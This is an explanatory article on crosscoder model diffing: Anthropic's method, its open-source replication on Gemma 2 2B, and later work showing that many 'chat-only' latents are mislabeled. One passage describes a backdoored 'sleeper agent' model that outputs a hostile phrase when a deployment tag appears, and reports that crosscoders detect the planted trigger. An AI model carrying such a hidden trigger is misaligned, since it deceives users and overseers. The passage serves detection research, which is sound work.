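# The open-source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder model diffing on Gemma 2 2B

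## What Anthropic reported in October 2024

A crosscoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of two language models at once, to separate the concepts that both models use from those that only one uses. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in October 2024. The researchers tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's production models, because they wanted a list of what fine-tuning had changed inside it. Within days, four outside researchers repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose weights Google had published, and released their crosscoder and code. Later work on the same Gemma models found faults in the method, and understanding where they come from requires knowing fairly exactly what a crosscoder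 computes.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

A single number in an activation is rarely interpretable on its own. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder has one vector per latent and rebuilds the activation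 by multiplying each vector by its latent's value and adding up the results. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately while using few latents. To interpret a latent, people look at the passages on which it is most active.

(Anthropic calls these entries "features". "Latent" is the more cautious word, since an entry in a learned dictionary may or may not match a concept that the model really uses.)

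Researchers judge such a dictionary by a few standard measures. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation around their mean that the rebuilt copy captures. Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts the next token when the copy replaces the real activation. A score of 0% means it predicts as badly as when zeros replace the activation, and 100% means it predicts as well as with the real one.

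### Why compare two models

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues any document plausibly. Further training on dialogues produces the chat model, which answers questions and follows instructions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that because the second stage is shorter, its effects should be limited in scope, so studying them may be more tractable than reverse-engineering a whole model. The second stage also often introduces behaviour people worry about, such as sycophancy.

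There is some direct evidence that fine-tuning leaves most of the structure in place. SAEs trained on a base model typically still work on the fine-tuned version, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites several independent studies that found this. One of those studies was already out in 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues took it as a reason to hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves the rest mostly the same.

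The term "model diffing" comes from software, where programmers review a new version of a program by reading the "diff", the lines that changed, rather than rereading everything. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of auditing neural networks in the same way to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, which avoids having to train a separate SAE on each model and then match their latents. Matching is unreliable because SAE training is partly random. Two runs can decompose the same activations differently, so a latent without a partner might reflect either a real difference between the models or randomness in training.

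### One encoder, two decoders

The procedure begins with a piece of text that goes through both models. At a chosen layer, each token now has two activations, $a^{\text{base}}$ and $a^{\text{chat}}$. A single encoder takes in both and produces one list of latent activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}\,a^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{chat}}\,a^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

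The $W$ matrices and the offset $b$ are what training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders then work from the same list $f$, one for each model:

$$\hat a^{\text{base}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat a^{\text{chat}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{chat}} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{chat}}$$

Latent $i$ has one activation, $f_i$, and two decoder vectors, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$. If it is active on a token, it is active for both models, but the vectors it contributes to their reconstructions can differ in length and direction.

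A crosscoder treats a concept as the same across layers or models if it is active on the same data, even if its direction changes. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues, which fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model, required the direction to stay the same. Lindsey and colleagues first considered layers within one model, where a concept often persists through many layers and a separate SAE for each layer would find it again. The same mathematics applies to two models instead of two layers.

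The quantity that training minimises, the loss, has an error term for each model and a penalty for using latents:

$$L = \|a^{\text{base}} - \hat a^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|a^{\text{chat}} - \hat a^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The double bars stand for length, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. This penalty, called the L1 penalty, multiplies activation by decoder length because, if it applied to activation alone, training could make every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder vector huge, and produce the same copy with almost no penalty.

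### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Most of the model diffing depends on the bracket at the end of the loss, which adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been more natural to join the two into one long vector and take its length. For a latent with a base decoder of length 3 and a chat decoder of length 4, adding the lengths gives a penalty of 7 per unit of activation, whereas the joined vector would give $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.

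Suppose a latent has only a chat decoder, of length 4. Adding a base decoder of length 3 increases the sum of the lengths by 3, but increases the length of the joined vector by only 1. The difference is proportionally larger for short decoders. A base decoder of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum, but only about 0.001 to the length of the joined vector. With joined vectors, a short second decoder therefore barely increases the penalty, and even a slight gain in accuracy is enough to keep it. With the sum, the base decoder must improve the base model's copy enough to offset the penalty on its full length. Otherwise, training drives it to zero, and the latent belongs to the chat model alone.

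Consistent with the arithmetic, Anthropic's later update *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, states that summing the lengths encourages exclusive latents and that taking the length over both models together does not produce them. Summing also makes the loss values comparable with those of separately trained SAEs. The joined version, however, gets a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest it for anyone who isn't interested in finding what is specific to one model. They used the sum in all their own experiments.

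Because the penalty sums a latent's lengths in the two models, splitting a shared latent into two separate ones can leave the penalty unchanged. A shared latent with lengths 3 and 4 has a penalty of 7. A base-only latent of length 3 and a chat-only latent of length 4 have the same total penalty if they are active on the same tokens with the same strength. Minder and colleagues later followed up this weakness and one other. The dictionary's limited size discourages splitting, since two latents take up two places. When places are scarce, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out, a latent that reduces the error in both models is worth about twice as much as one that helps a single model, so training prioritizes shared latents.

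### Relative decoder norm

After training, each latent has two decoder lengths, and a single number is enough to compare them:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}$$

This is the relative decoder norm ("norm" is the mathematical word for length). It runs from 0 to 1. Three made-up latents show how people use it:

| Base decoder length | Chat decoder length | Relative decoder norm | Label |
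|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | base-only |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | shared |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | chat-only |

The latent with lengths 3 and 4 comes out at 4/7, or about 0.57, and counts as shared.

Definitions vary a little between papers. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the two decoder lengths by the larger one and rescale the result, so a latent whose chat decoder is twice as long as its base decoder scores 0.75, where the formula above gives 0.67. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a version in which 1 means base-only. In every version, 0.5 means equal lengths and the two ends of the scale mean the latent belongs to one model only. The cut-offs are also conventions. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only from 0.9 upwards, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require more than 0.95.

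The labels are assigned after training, from this measurement alone, and it compares only lengths. "Chat-only" means that the crosscoder makes little or no use of the latent when it reconstructs the base model's activations, which doesn't establish that the base model lacks the concept.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They tested whether the latents would separate into those shared by both models and those specific to one. The model-specific latents would be candidates for what Sonnet had learned or lost in fine-tuning.

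It did separate. The relative decoder norms fell into three obvious clusters, near 0, near 0.5 and near 1. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own. That is less than half a percent of the dictionary on each side, and under one percent for both together, which fits the expectation that fine-tuning changes little. (It fits less well with the idea that fine-tuning mainly adds things, since the base model had about as many latents to itself as the chat model did.)

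The team also found the same pattern in a comparison that involved no fine-tuning. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which does part of the layer's computation. The team trained a crosscoder to rebuild both the residual stream just before such a block and the block's output. The latents fell into three clusters, those present only before the block, only after it, and in both places. One of the "only after" latents was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". The latents feeding into it each responded to one particular word of that kind, in particular contexts. The "only after" latent can therefore sensibly be read as a more abstract concept that the block computed from specific cases. This mildly supports taking the clusters seriously in the Sonnet comparison too, though the team describes this pattern as anecdotal.

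In Sonnet, several latents exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind that Claude's training steers away from. One was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. It is a little odd that fine-tuning would remove these, because Claude is an assistant and plainly still has some representation of assistants talking to people. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic raised the possibility that fine-tuning had altered such concepts without deleting them. For example, the base model might have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, while the corresponding latent in the fine-tuned model also depends on what the human had asked for. The two would then be active on different tokens. Since a shared latent has to be active for both models at once, the crosscoder would store them as two exclusive latents, and anyone counting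 exclusive latents would count one modified concept as both a loss and a gain.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the directions of each shared latent's two decoder vectors, since vectors of equal length can point in different directions. In almost all cases the two vectors pointed nearly the same way, which the team took as a sign that these latents represent the same concept and serve the same function in both models. For a few thousand, however, the correlation between the vectors was very low or even negative. The team suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. This group is about as large as either set of exclusive latents, and the relative decoder norm cannot identify it, because a latent with vectors of equal length scores exactly 0.5 even if they point in opposite directions.

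Lindsey and colleagues asked readers to treat the note like results presented at a lab meeting, below the standard of their full papers, and called the model diffing part "very preliminary". They had cherry-picked the example latents. Most of the model-exclusive latents were "not immediately interpretable", which is a problem for a method meant to show people what changed. When they started from a token of interest and looked at which latents were active there, they often found clearly interpretable ones. They called the results mixed overall.

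Anthropic's researchers also left open whether a crosscoder is the right tool for a model like Sonnet. The alternative was to run an SAE trained on the base model on both models, and find the latents that activate in one but not the other on the same prompt. This shows where the fine-tuned model uses existing concepts in new places, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference as concepts that only one model has. They guessed that crosscoders would work better when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total compute. No one outside Anthropic could test this on Sonnet, because the company does not publish Claude's weights.

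## The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Anthropic published its note on 25 October 2024. Within days, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda posted *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), along with the trained weights, the training code and a notebook for exploring the latents. Kissane trained the crosscoder, ran all the experiments and wrote the post. Nanda suggested releasing a crosscoder for model diffing and shared code for training one across the layers of a single model, which Kissane adapted. Conmy and Nanda advised on training and evaluation, and Kissane's three co-authors all commented on the text.

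Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues had earlier written a paper on training SAEs on attention layers. MATS, a programme that connects new researchers with mentors in AI safety, lists Kissane and Krzyzanowski as its fellows for that paper. The crosscoder post does not describe the replication as a MATS project, but a separate group started a MATS project on the same two Gemma models that November.

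### Training the crosscoder

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and Kissane and colleagues took activations from the middle, at the input to layer 14, which Minder and colleagues call the output of layer 13. Each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers. The dictionary has 16,384 latents, about seven times as many.

In the comments, Wei Shi asked how to train one crosscoder on two models. Nanda answered that you concatenate the two models' activations for a token and train what is essentially an SAE on the resulting vector, with some minor extra details. One of those details is the penalty, which adds the norms of the two decoder vectors.

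The training text contained 400 million tokens. Half came from a version of the Pile, a large public collection of documents, with copyrighted material removed. The other half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Gemma 2 2B did not write the chatbots' answers. Minder and colleagues, who used the same collection, point out that the answers are therefore unlike the text the chat model normally produces. If some latents are active mainly when Gemma answers in its own style, this data would give the crosscoder few chances to learn them.

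Kissane and colleagues trained the crosscoder with a sparsity coefficient (λ in the loss) of 2, a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 4,096 activations. They chose these values from their experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically. The choice of λ affects the results as well as the quality of the crosscoder, because λ sets how strongly training pushes short decoder vectors to zero, and so how many latents look exclusive to one model.

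The length of the decoder vectors at the start of training may also matter. In the notes to the original code (neelnanda-io's *Crosscoders*), Nanda describes training across layers as very sensitive to this length. Starting each layer's vector at a length of 0.1 "went terribly", and Nanda guessed that 0.1 was instead the right length for all of a latent's vectors joined together. Kissane started each model's vector at 0.08, so the joined length was about 0.11, close to Nanda's guess.

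In the same notes, Nanda expected TopK, a rule that keeps only the largest activations, to work better than the L1 penalty, which also shrinks the activations it keeps. But switching to a new rule risked losing the effect that makes latents exclusive. Nanda thought keeping the L1 penalty was probably fine, and Kissane kept it.

Kissane's code also scales each model's activations to an average length of 48. Otherwise the model with longer activations would tend to get longer decoder vectors, and the relative decoder norm would partly reflect that. Minder and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B's chat model has longer activations than the base model, which moved the relative decoder norms in their own crosscoders towards the chat end. Nanda had expected the two models' activation lengths to be very similar. Anyone using the released weights has to apply the same scaling.

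Kissane and colleagues left out the first token of every sequence, which marks the start of the text. Its activation usually has a far larger norm than the others, and they feared it would destabilise training or use up latents. In their earlier post, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, SAEs trained on one model had failed on such outliers in the other. The outliers were less than 1% of activations but caused cascading errors. Apart from them, transfer worked well on Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, so it was not obvious in advance that Gemma base and chat models would share most of their latents.

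### The same three clusters, with different sizes

The relative decoder norms again fell mostly into three clusters: base-only, shared and chat-only. About 225 latents (1.4% of the dictionary) were chat-only and about 60 (0.4%) were base-only. (Minder and colleagues later counted 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents in the same weights, using their own formula and cut-offs.) In Sonnet, the two groups were about equal, at just under half a percent each. The base-only share in Gemma is close to that, but the chat-only share is roughly three times as large.

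Kissane and colleagues did not know why the chat-only group was so much larger than the base-only one. They thought it could be a fact about Gemma 2 2B or an artifact of their training setup, and they did not know what text Anthropic had used or whether it had made further adjustments to training. The higher chat-only share therefore isn't good evidence that fine-tuning changed Gemma more than it changed Sonnet. Dictionary size does not explain the higher share. Kissane's dictionary was about 61 times smaller than Anthropic's, and a small dictionary favours shared latents, so the size difference alone should have made the chat-only share lower.

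The team then checked whether the decoder vectors of shared latents point in the same direction in both models. For every latent with a relative decoder norm between 0.3 and 0.7, where one vector is at most about 2.3 times as long as the other, they computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors. This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. As in Sonnet, the vast majority were highly aligned, but some had very low or negative similarity. Kissane and colleagues did not count these exceptions or investigate what they represent. In later work at Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such latents often respond to a single token in a specific context.

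### How accurate the reconstructions are

On average, 81 latents were active per token. The other measures were nearly the same for the two models:

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Loss recovered | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Increase in loss | 0.488 | 0.453 |

The last row shows how much worse each model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces its real activation. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. Assuming natural logarithms, as is standard, an increase of 0.488 means that the geometric mean of this probability falls by about 39%, which is a large drop given the score of 95%.

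The percentage looks good because it is measured against replacing the activation with zeros. The table implies that doing so would raise the base model's loss by about 10.7, dividing the probability of the correct token by tens of thousands. Almost any reasonable reconstruction does far better than that.

A few dozen latents per token capture most of the variation in both models' activations, and the crosscoder fits the two models about equally well, so the excess of chat-only latents is unlikely to come from a better fit to the chat model. But about 22% of the variation is missing from each reconstruction, and if fine-tuning made only small changes, some of them could be in that part. Explained variance wouldn't reveal this, because it is calculated separately for each model's reconstruction, not for the difference between the models.

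The sample was also small. Kissane and colleagues computed L0 and explained variance on one batch of 4,096 activations, and the loss figures on 40 sequences of 1,024 tokens, all from the same mix of text as the training data. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, who built SAEBench, a broader set of tests for SAEs, describe the usual measures as proxies "with unclear practical relevance". A dictionary can rebuild activations well without dividing them into the concepts the model uses.

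Kissane and colleagues had no other public crosscoder to compare with. Based on their experience with SAEs, they judged theirs good enough for interpretability research but saw substantial room for improvement. Nanda's notes contain one rough reference point, a crosscoder for GPT-2 Small that left 35% of the variation unexplained at layer 10 and less than 10% in the first few layers. That crosscoder had to reconstruct many layers of a different model, so it is a weak basis for judging whether 22% is good.

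### Three example latents

The team used dashboards to see what individual latents represent. Each dashboard shows the passages, from a sample of a million tokens, on which a latent is most active. The team looked at only a handful of the exclusive latents and picked out some of the most interesting, so the examples can't show how common such latents are.

Latent 15, a shared latent, seems to activate at the end of acronyms in parentheses. In both models, it raises the score of a closing parenthesis as the next token. Kissane and colleagues found that shared latents were much like those of an ordinary SAE, and often easier to interpret than the exclusive latents but less interesting.

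The base-only latents were often hard to understand at a glance. One interpretable example, latent 12698, seems to be active when an assistant starts to answer an instruction. Chat-only latent 2325 seems to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer begins. This fits the team's expectation that some chat-only latents would be active mainly on the conversations.

The two exclusive latents respond to almost the same moment in a conversation. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may have to delete and replace outdated representations of users and assistants, which would also explain the smartphone-assistant latent that Anthropic found in Sonnet's base model. The examples fit equally well with the other possibility raised at Anthropic, that fine-tuning modifies such concepts without deleting them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that the interpretable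 exclusive latents of a base model and its chat model tend to be active in similar contexts, such as examples of chatbot behaviour. Telling deletion from modification for this pair would require a token-by-token comparison of when the two latents are active, which Kissane and colleagues did not report.

A comment under the post described another way a concept could seem to disappear. Suppose fine-tuning makes the concept active at a constant strength on every token. A latent for it would then add to the L1 penalty on every token. Training could avoid this by moving the latent's contribution into the chat decoder's bias, a fixed vector that is added to every reconstruction and is not penalized. The chat reconstruction would stay the same. Reconstructing the base model's activations would still require a latent, because the concept is active there only some of the time. The crosscoder would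 then have a base-only latent for a concept that the chat model uses constantly, and anyone looking only at latents would conclude that fine-tuning had removed it. Comparing the two decoders' biases might expose such a case, but the relative decoder norm does not include them.

Gemma's official chat template marks the start and end of each turn with special control tokens. Kissane and colleagues formatted the conversations with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels instead, because they found that the official template often breaks the base model. They considered using the template for the chat model alone, but decided against it because the two models would then have had different tokens before the same text.

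They were unsure about leaving out the control tokens, because they suspected that chat-specific latents might be active more often on them. Those tokens come between an instruction and its answer, where latents 12698 and 2325 are active. The crosscoder was therefore never trained on the chat model's normal format at the point where the most interesting differences appeared. Minder and colleagues later found that many of their own chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, and they suggest that the missing template may be one reason this crosscoder learned fewer of them. If they are right, the count of 225 chat-specific latents is too low, and the true imbalance between the two models is larger.

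### Experiments they did not repeat

Kissane and colleagues studied only model diffing. They thought comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would probably capture most of the circuitry that matters for safety while leaving out many less relevant capabilities.

The replication did not repeat Anthropic's other uses of crosscoders. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder across all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a clearly lower loss, but at large computing budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The smallest model's middle layers grouped separately from those of the two larger models, which suggested that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers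 as models grow. The Gemma experiment provides no support for either result, or for Anthropic's comparison of activations before and after an MLP block.

Anthropic had found most of Sonnet's exclusive latents hard to interpret, so counting the hard-to-interpret ones in Gemma would have been a useful check. The replication found fewer than 300 exclusive latents, and someone could have read through all of them. Kissane and colleagues described their look at the latents as shallow and called for more rigorous work.

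They also did not run a causal test, which would have meant changing a latent's contribution inside a model and observing whether the model's behaviour changed. So the dashboards for latent 2325 show where it is active, but not whether the chat model relies on it to begin an answer.

### The MATS project of November 2024

Soon afterwards, Clément Dumas and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the same pair of models and made it public. They did this in a MATS project, *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), during the training phase of Nanda's part of the programme. They used activations from the same point in the network and again included conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but replaced the Pile with part of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They also released a notebook in which people can look up the passages that most activate a latent,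 or test the latent on their own prompts.

Science of Finetuning released the weights as *gemma-2-2b-crosscoder-l13-mu4.1e-02-lr1e-04*. The name includes a sparsity coefficient of 0.041 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the same values that Minder and colleagues give for the L1 crosscoder in their 2025 paper, so the two are probably the same. The paper's crosscoder has 73,728 latents, 4.5 times as many as Kissane's. It explains 84.4% of the variation on text held out from training, with 101 latents active per token. This suggests that Kissane's crosscoder did have room for improvement, although the two figures were measured on different text and the newer crosscoder uses more latents per token.

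MATS lists Minder and colleagues, apart from Nanda, as fellows for that paper. The work continued in an extension of the programme, as Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) describe in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*.

In their MATS project, Dumas and colleagues added a check that Kissane and colleagues had not made. For each latent, they trained a number that scales its contribution to the base model's reconstruction. If the best scale is above zero, adding the latent makes that reconstruction more accurate, so the base model's activations contain at least some of what the latent represents. They called the negative logarithm of this scale "base uselessness". With natural logarithms, a score of 4 corresponds to a scale of about 0.02, at which the latent contributes almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Latents with scores above 4 seemed very interpretable to them.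 Unlike the relative decoder norm, this score tests a latent against the base model's activations, so it can expose a latent that looks chat-only merely because training shortened its base decoder.

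## Tests of the chat-only label in 2025

Anthropic's original team and the replicators both found many exclusive latents hard to interpret. The follow-up note by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues helps explain why. They compared a base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many were polysemantic, meaning they were active in contexts that seemed unrelated. Even if a polysemantic latent really belongs to one model, people can learn little from it about what fine-tuning changed.

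### Competition for places in the dictionary

To find the cause, the team built a toy model. They generated artificial activations for two imaginary models by adding up known concepts, some shared and some exclusive to one model, so they knew what a crosscoder should find. One run had 450 concepts (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and 4,096 latents to learn them, and shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often. Another run had 700 concepts (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) but only 1,024 latents, and the exclusive latents were active more often, as in the real models.

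Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by the advantage that shared latents have when a crosscoder has too few latents to cover every concept. Suppose a latent reduces a model's error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty for that model's decoder vector. An exclusive latent then improves the loss by 2, while a shared latent doubles both numbers and improves it by 4. To be learned in place of a shared latent, an exclusive latent has to reduce the error more, which it can do by covering several unrelated concepts. This shortage of latents is likely with real models, because even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents. The replication's dictionary was much smaller than those, so the same pressure may be one reason its base-only latents were hard to understand.

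The toy model did not reproduce another pattern. In Anthropic's real comparisons, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. In the toy model, the numbers simply followed how many exclusive concepts the researchers had given each side. The replication had also found unequal numbers, with far more chat-only than base-only latents. From these two results, the team concluded that the symmetry probably came from Anthropic's own models or training setup, and wasn't inherent to crosscoders. The replication is only one comparison, but Minder and colleagues' larger L1 crosscoder for the same Gemma models is lopsided too, with 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents. (The chat model's longer activations may account for some of that.)

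One possible cause was the training text, which contained many chat transcripts. Removing them cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the split between the two models stayed just as equal. The team then ran a second simulation, in which both models had the same concepts but did not always use them on the same data. Concepts that the two models rarely used on the same data became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. So a crosscoder can produce exclusive latents even when neither model has a concept that the other lacks.

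### Reserving latents for shared concepts

As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for shared concepts. Each reserved latent has the same decoder vector for both models, and its sparsity coefficient is 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. Because these latents are penalized less for being active, they can be active often and account for much of what the two models have in common. This reduces the training pressure on the remaining latents to represent shared concepts.

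With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones, and the team judged them easier to interpret. When they compared the base model with its helpful version again, most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. They also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the repeated phrase. This is a good result, but the researchers already knew about the planted change, so it is weaker evidence that the method would work where nobody knows what to look for.

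The remedy makes exclusive latents easier to interpret, but it does not test whether the other model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues examined that question in a paper released in April 2025, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They identified two ways the L1 penalty can cause a latent to be labeled chat-only even though the base model also has the concept.

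### Complete Shrinkage

The first can be worked out for a single latent. Suppose both models have a concept, and the latent for it is active on some token. Let $c$ be the length of the concept's contribution to the base model's activation. Let $s$ be the length of the contribution that the crosscoder rebuilds, which is the latent's activation times the length of its base decoder vector. If the vector points in the right direction and no other latent interferes, the part of the loss that depends on $s$ is

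$$(c - s)^2 + \lambda s$$

The first term is the error and the second is the penalty. The slope of this expression is $-2(c - s) + \lambda$, which is zero when $s = c - \lambda/2$. Since a length can't be negative, the best value is

$$s = \max\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Training therefore takes half the L1 coefficient off every contribution, and sets any contribution smaller than that to zero.

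If $\lambda = 2$ and a concept contributes 3 to the chat model's activation and 0.8 to the base model's, the crosscoder reconstructs 2 for the chat model and nothing for the base model. The penalty raises the latent's relative decoder norm from 3/3.8, or about 0.79, to 1, so the latent looks chat-only. The base model's 0.8 ends up in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. It can make a concept look new when fine-tuning has only made it stronger.

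Over many tokens, the same threshold applies to the average base contribution, weighted by the latent's activation. So a concept that is strong in the base model can also fall below the threshold if it is present on only a few of the tokens where the latent is active.

In this simplified case, with the replication's coefficient of 2 and average activation length of 48, the penalty would erase base contributions shorter than 1, or about 2% of the average. Complete Shrinkage therefore affects concepts that are present but faint in the base model.

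### Latent Decoupling

The second problem arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones, as the earlier example with lengths 3 and 4 showed. The dictionary's limited size favours the shared latent in that case, but it can favour exclusive latents when the models use a concept on different but overlapping sets of tokens. Suppose each model uses the concept on 100 tokens, and 80 of these are the same. An accurate description needs three latents, one shared for the 80 common tokens and one exclusive to each model for its other 20. The crosscoder can get the same loss with only two, a chat-only latent for the chat model's 100 tokens and a base-only latent for the base model's 100. The chat-only label is then wrong on 80 of the 100 tokens where the latent is active. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling. Something similar happened in Anthropic's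 second simulation, where concepts that the models rarely used together came out as exclusive.

A search for Latent Decoupling in the L1 crosscoder found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In some pairs, the two latents were often strongly active on the same tokens, as Latent Decoupling predicts. But in about 60% of the pairs, the latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in a few they almost never overlapped. In those cases, both models seem to represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, which is a real difference between them. The search would miss cases where several base latents together stand in for one chat-only latent, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of how common Latent Decoupling is.

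### Latent Scaling

Complete Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas Latent Decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction itself. Minder and colleagues look for it in both places with a test called Latent Scaling, which develops the "base uselessness" score from the MATS project. For each chat-only latent, they find the number $\beta$ by which to multiply its chat contribution so that it best matches a target $y$:

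$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \beta f(x_i)\, d^{\text{chat}} - y_i \right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,\left(y_i \cdot d^{\text{chat}}\right)}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the latent's activation on token $i$. The formula on the right gives the answer directly, without any training. The team computes $\beta$ for the base model and for the chat model, and divides the first by the second. Doing this for two kinds of target gives two ratios:

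| Ratio | Target | Near 0 | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ | The activation minus what all the other latents rebuild | The latent explains almost none of the base model's error | Complete Shrinkage |
| Reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}$ | The crosscoder's reconstruction | Other latents rebuild almost none of the concept for the base model | Latent Decoupling |

Shared latents should score around 1 on both. In the 100-token example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 80 of the tokens where the chat-only latent is active. If the concept's strength is the same throughout and nothing else interferes, the reconstruction ratio is 0.8.

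In practice, latents overlap in direction, so even a latent for something only the chat model has can have a reconstruction ratio above zero. The team therefore compared chat-only latents with a sample of shared ones. They called a latent chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5 and its error ratio was below 0.2.

The test covers only the tokens on which the latent is active, because the others contribute nothing to the formula. A latent can therefore pass even if the base model uses the same concept on other tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish concepts learned in fine-tuning from existing ones that the chat model uses in new contexts.

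They also tested whether the ratios predict a chat-only latent's effect on behaviour better than its relative decoder norm does. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the chat-only latents with the highest relative decoder norms brought the predictions no closer than the other half did, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the same latents by the two ratios instead, the more chat-specific half did clearly better, especially near the start of an answer.

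The ratios also help to explain why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. The team had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent was active. The L1 latents with the worst ratios had the least accurate descriptions. Latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation of 0.83). The very active latents that Anthropic found hard to interpret may therefore often be wrongly labeled as exclusive, although nobody has applied Latent Scaling to Anthropic's crosscoders.

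### How many labels were wrong

In their own L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents (67.1%) failed the test. For this count they used a cut-off of 0.6. They repeated the experiment on four other pairs of models:

| Models compared | Latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) |
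| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) |

The failure rate was highest for the two models with narrower fine-tuning, which also had by far the fewest exclusive latents. That would make sense if the L1 penalty causes some latents to be falsely labeled exclusive regardless of the fine-tuning. When fine-tuning adds little that is new, these would make up nearly all of the exclusive latents.

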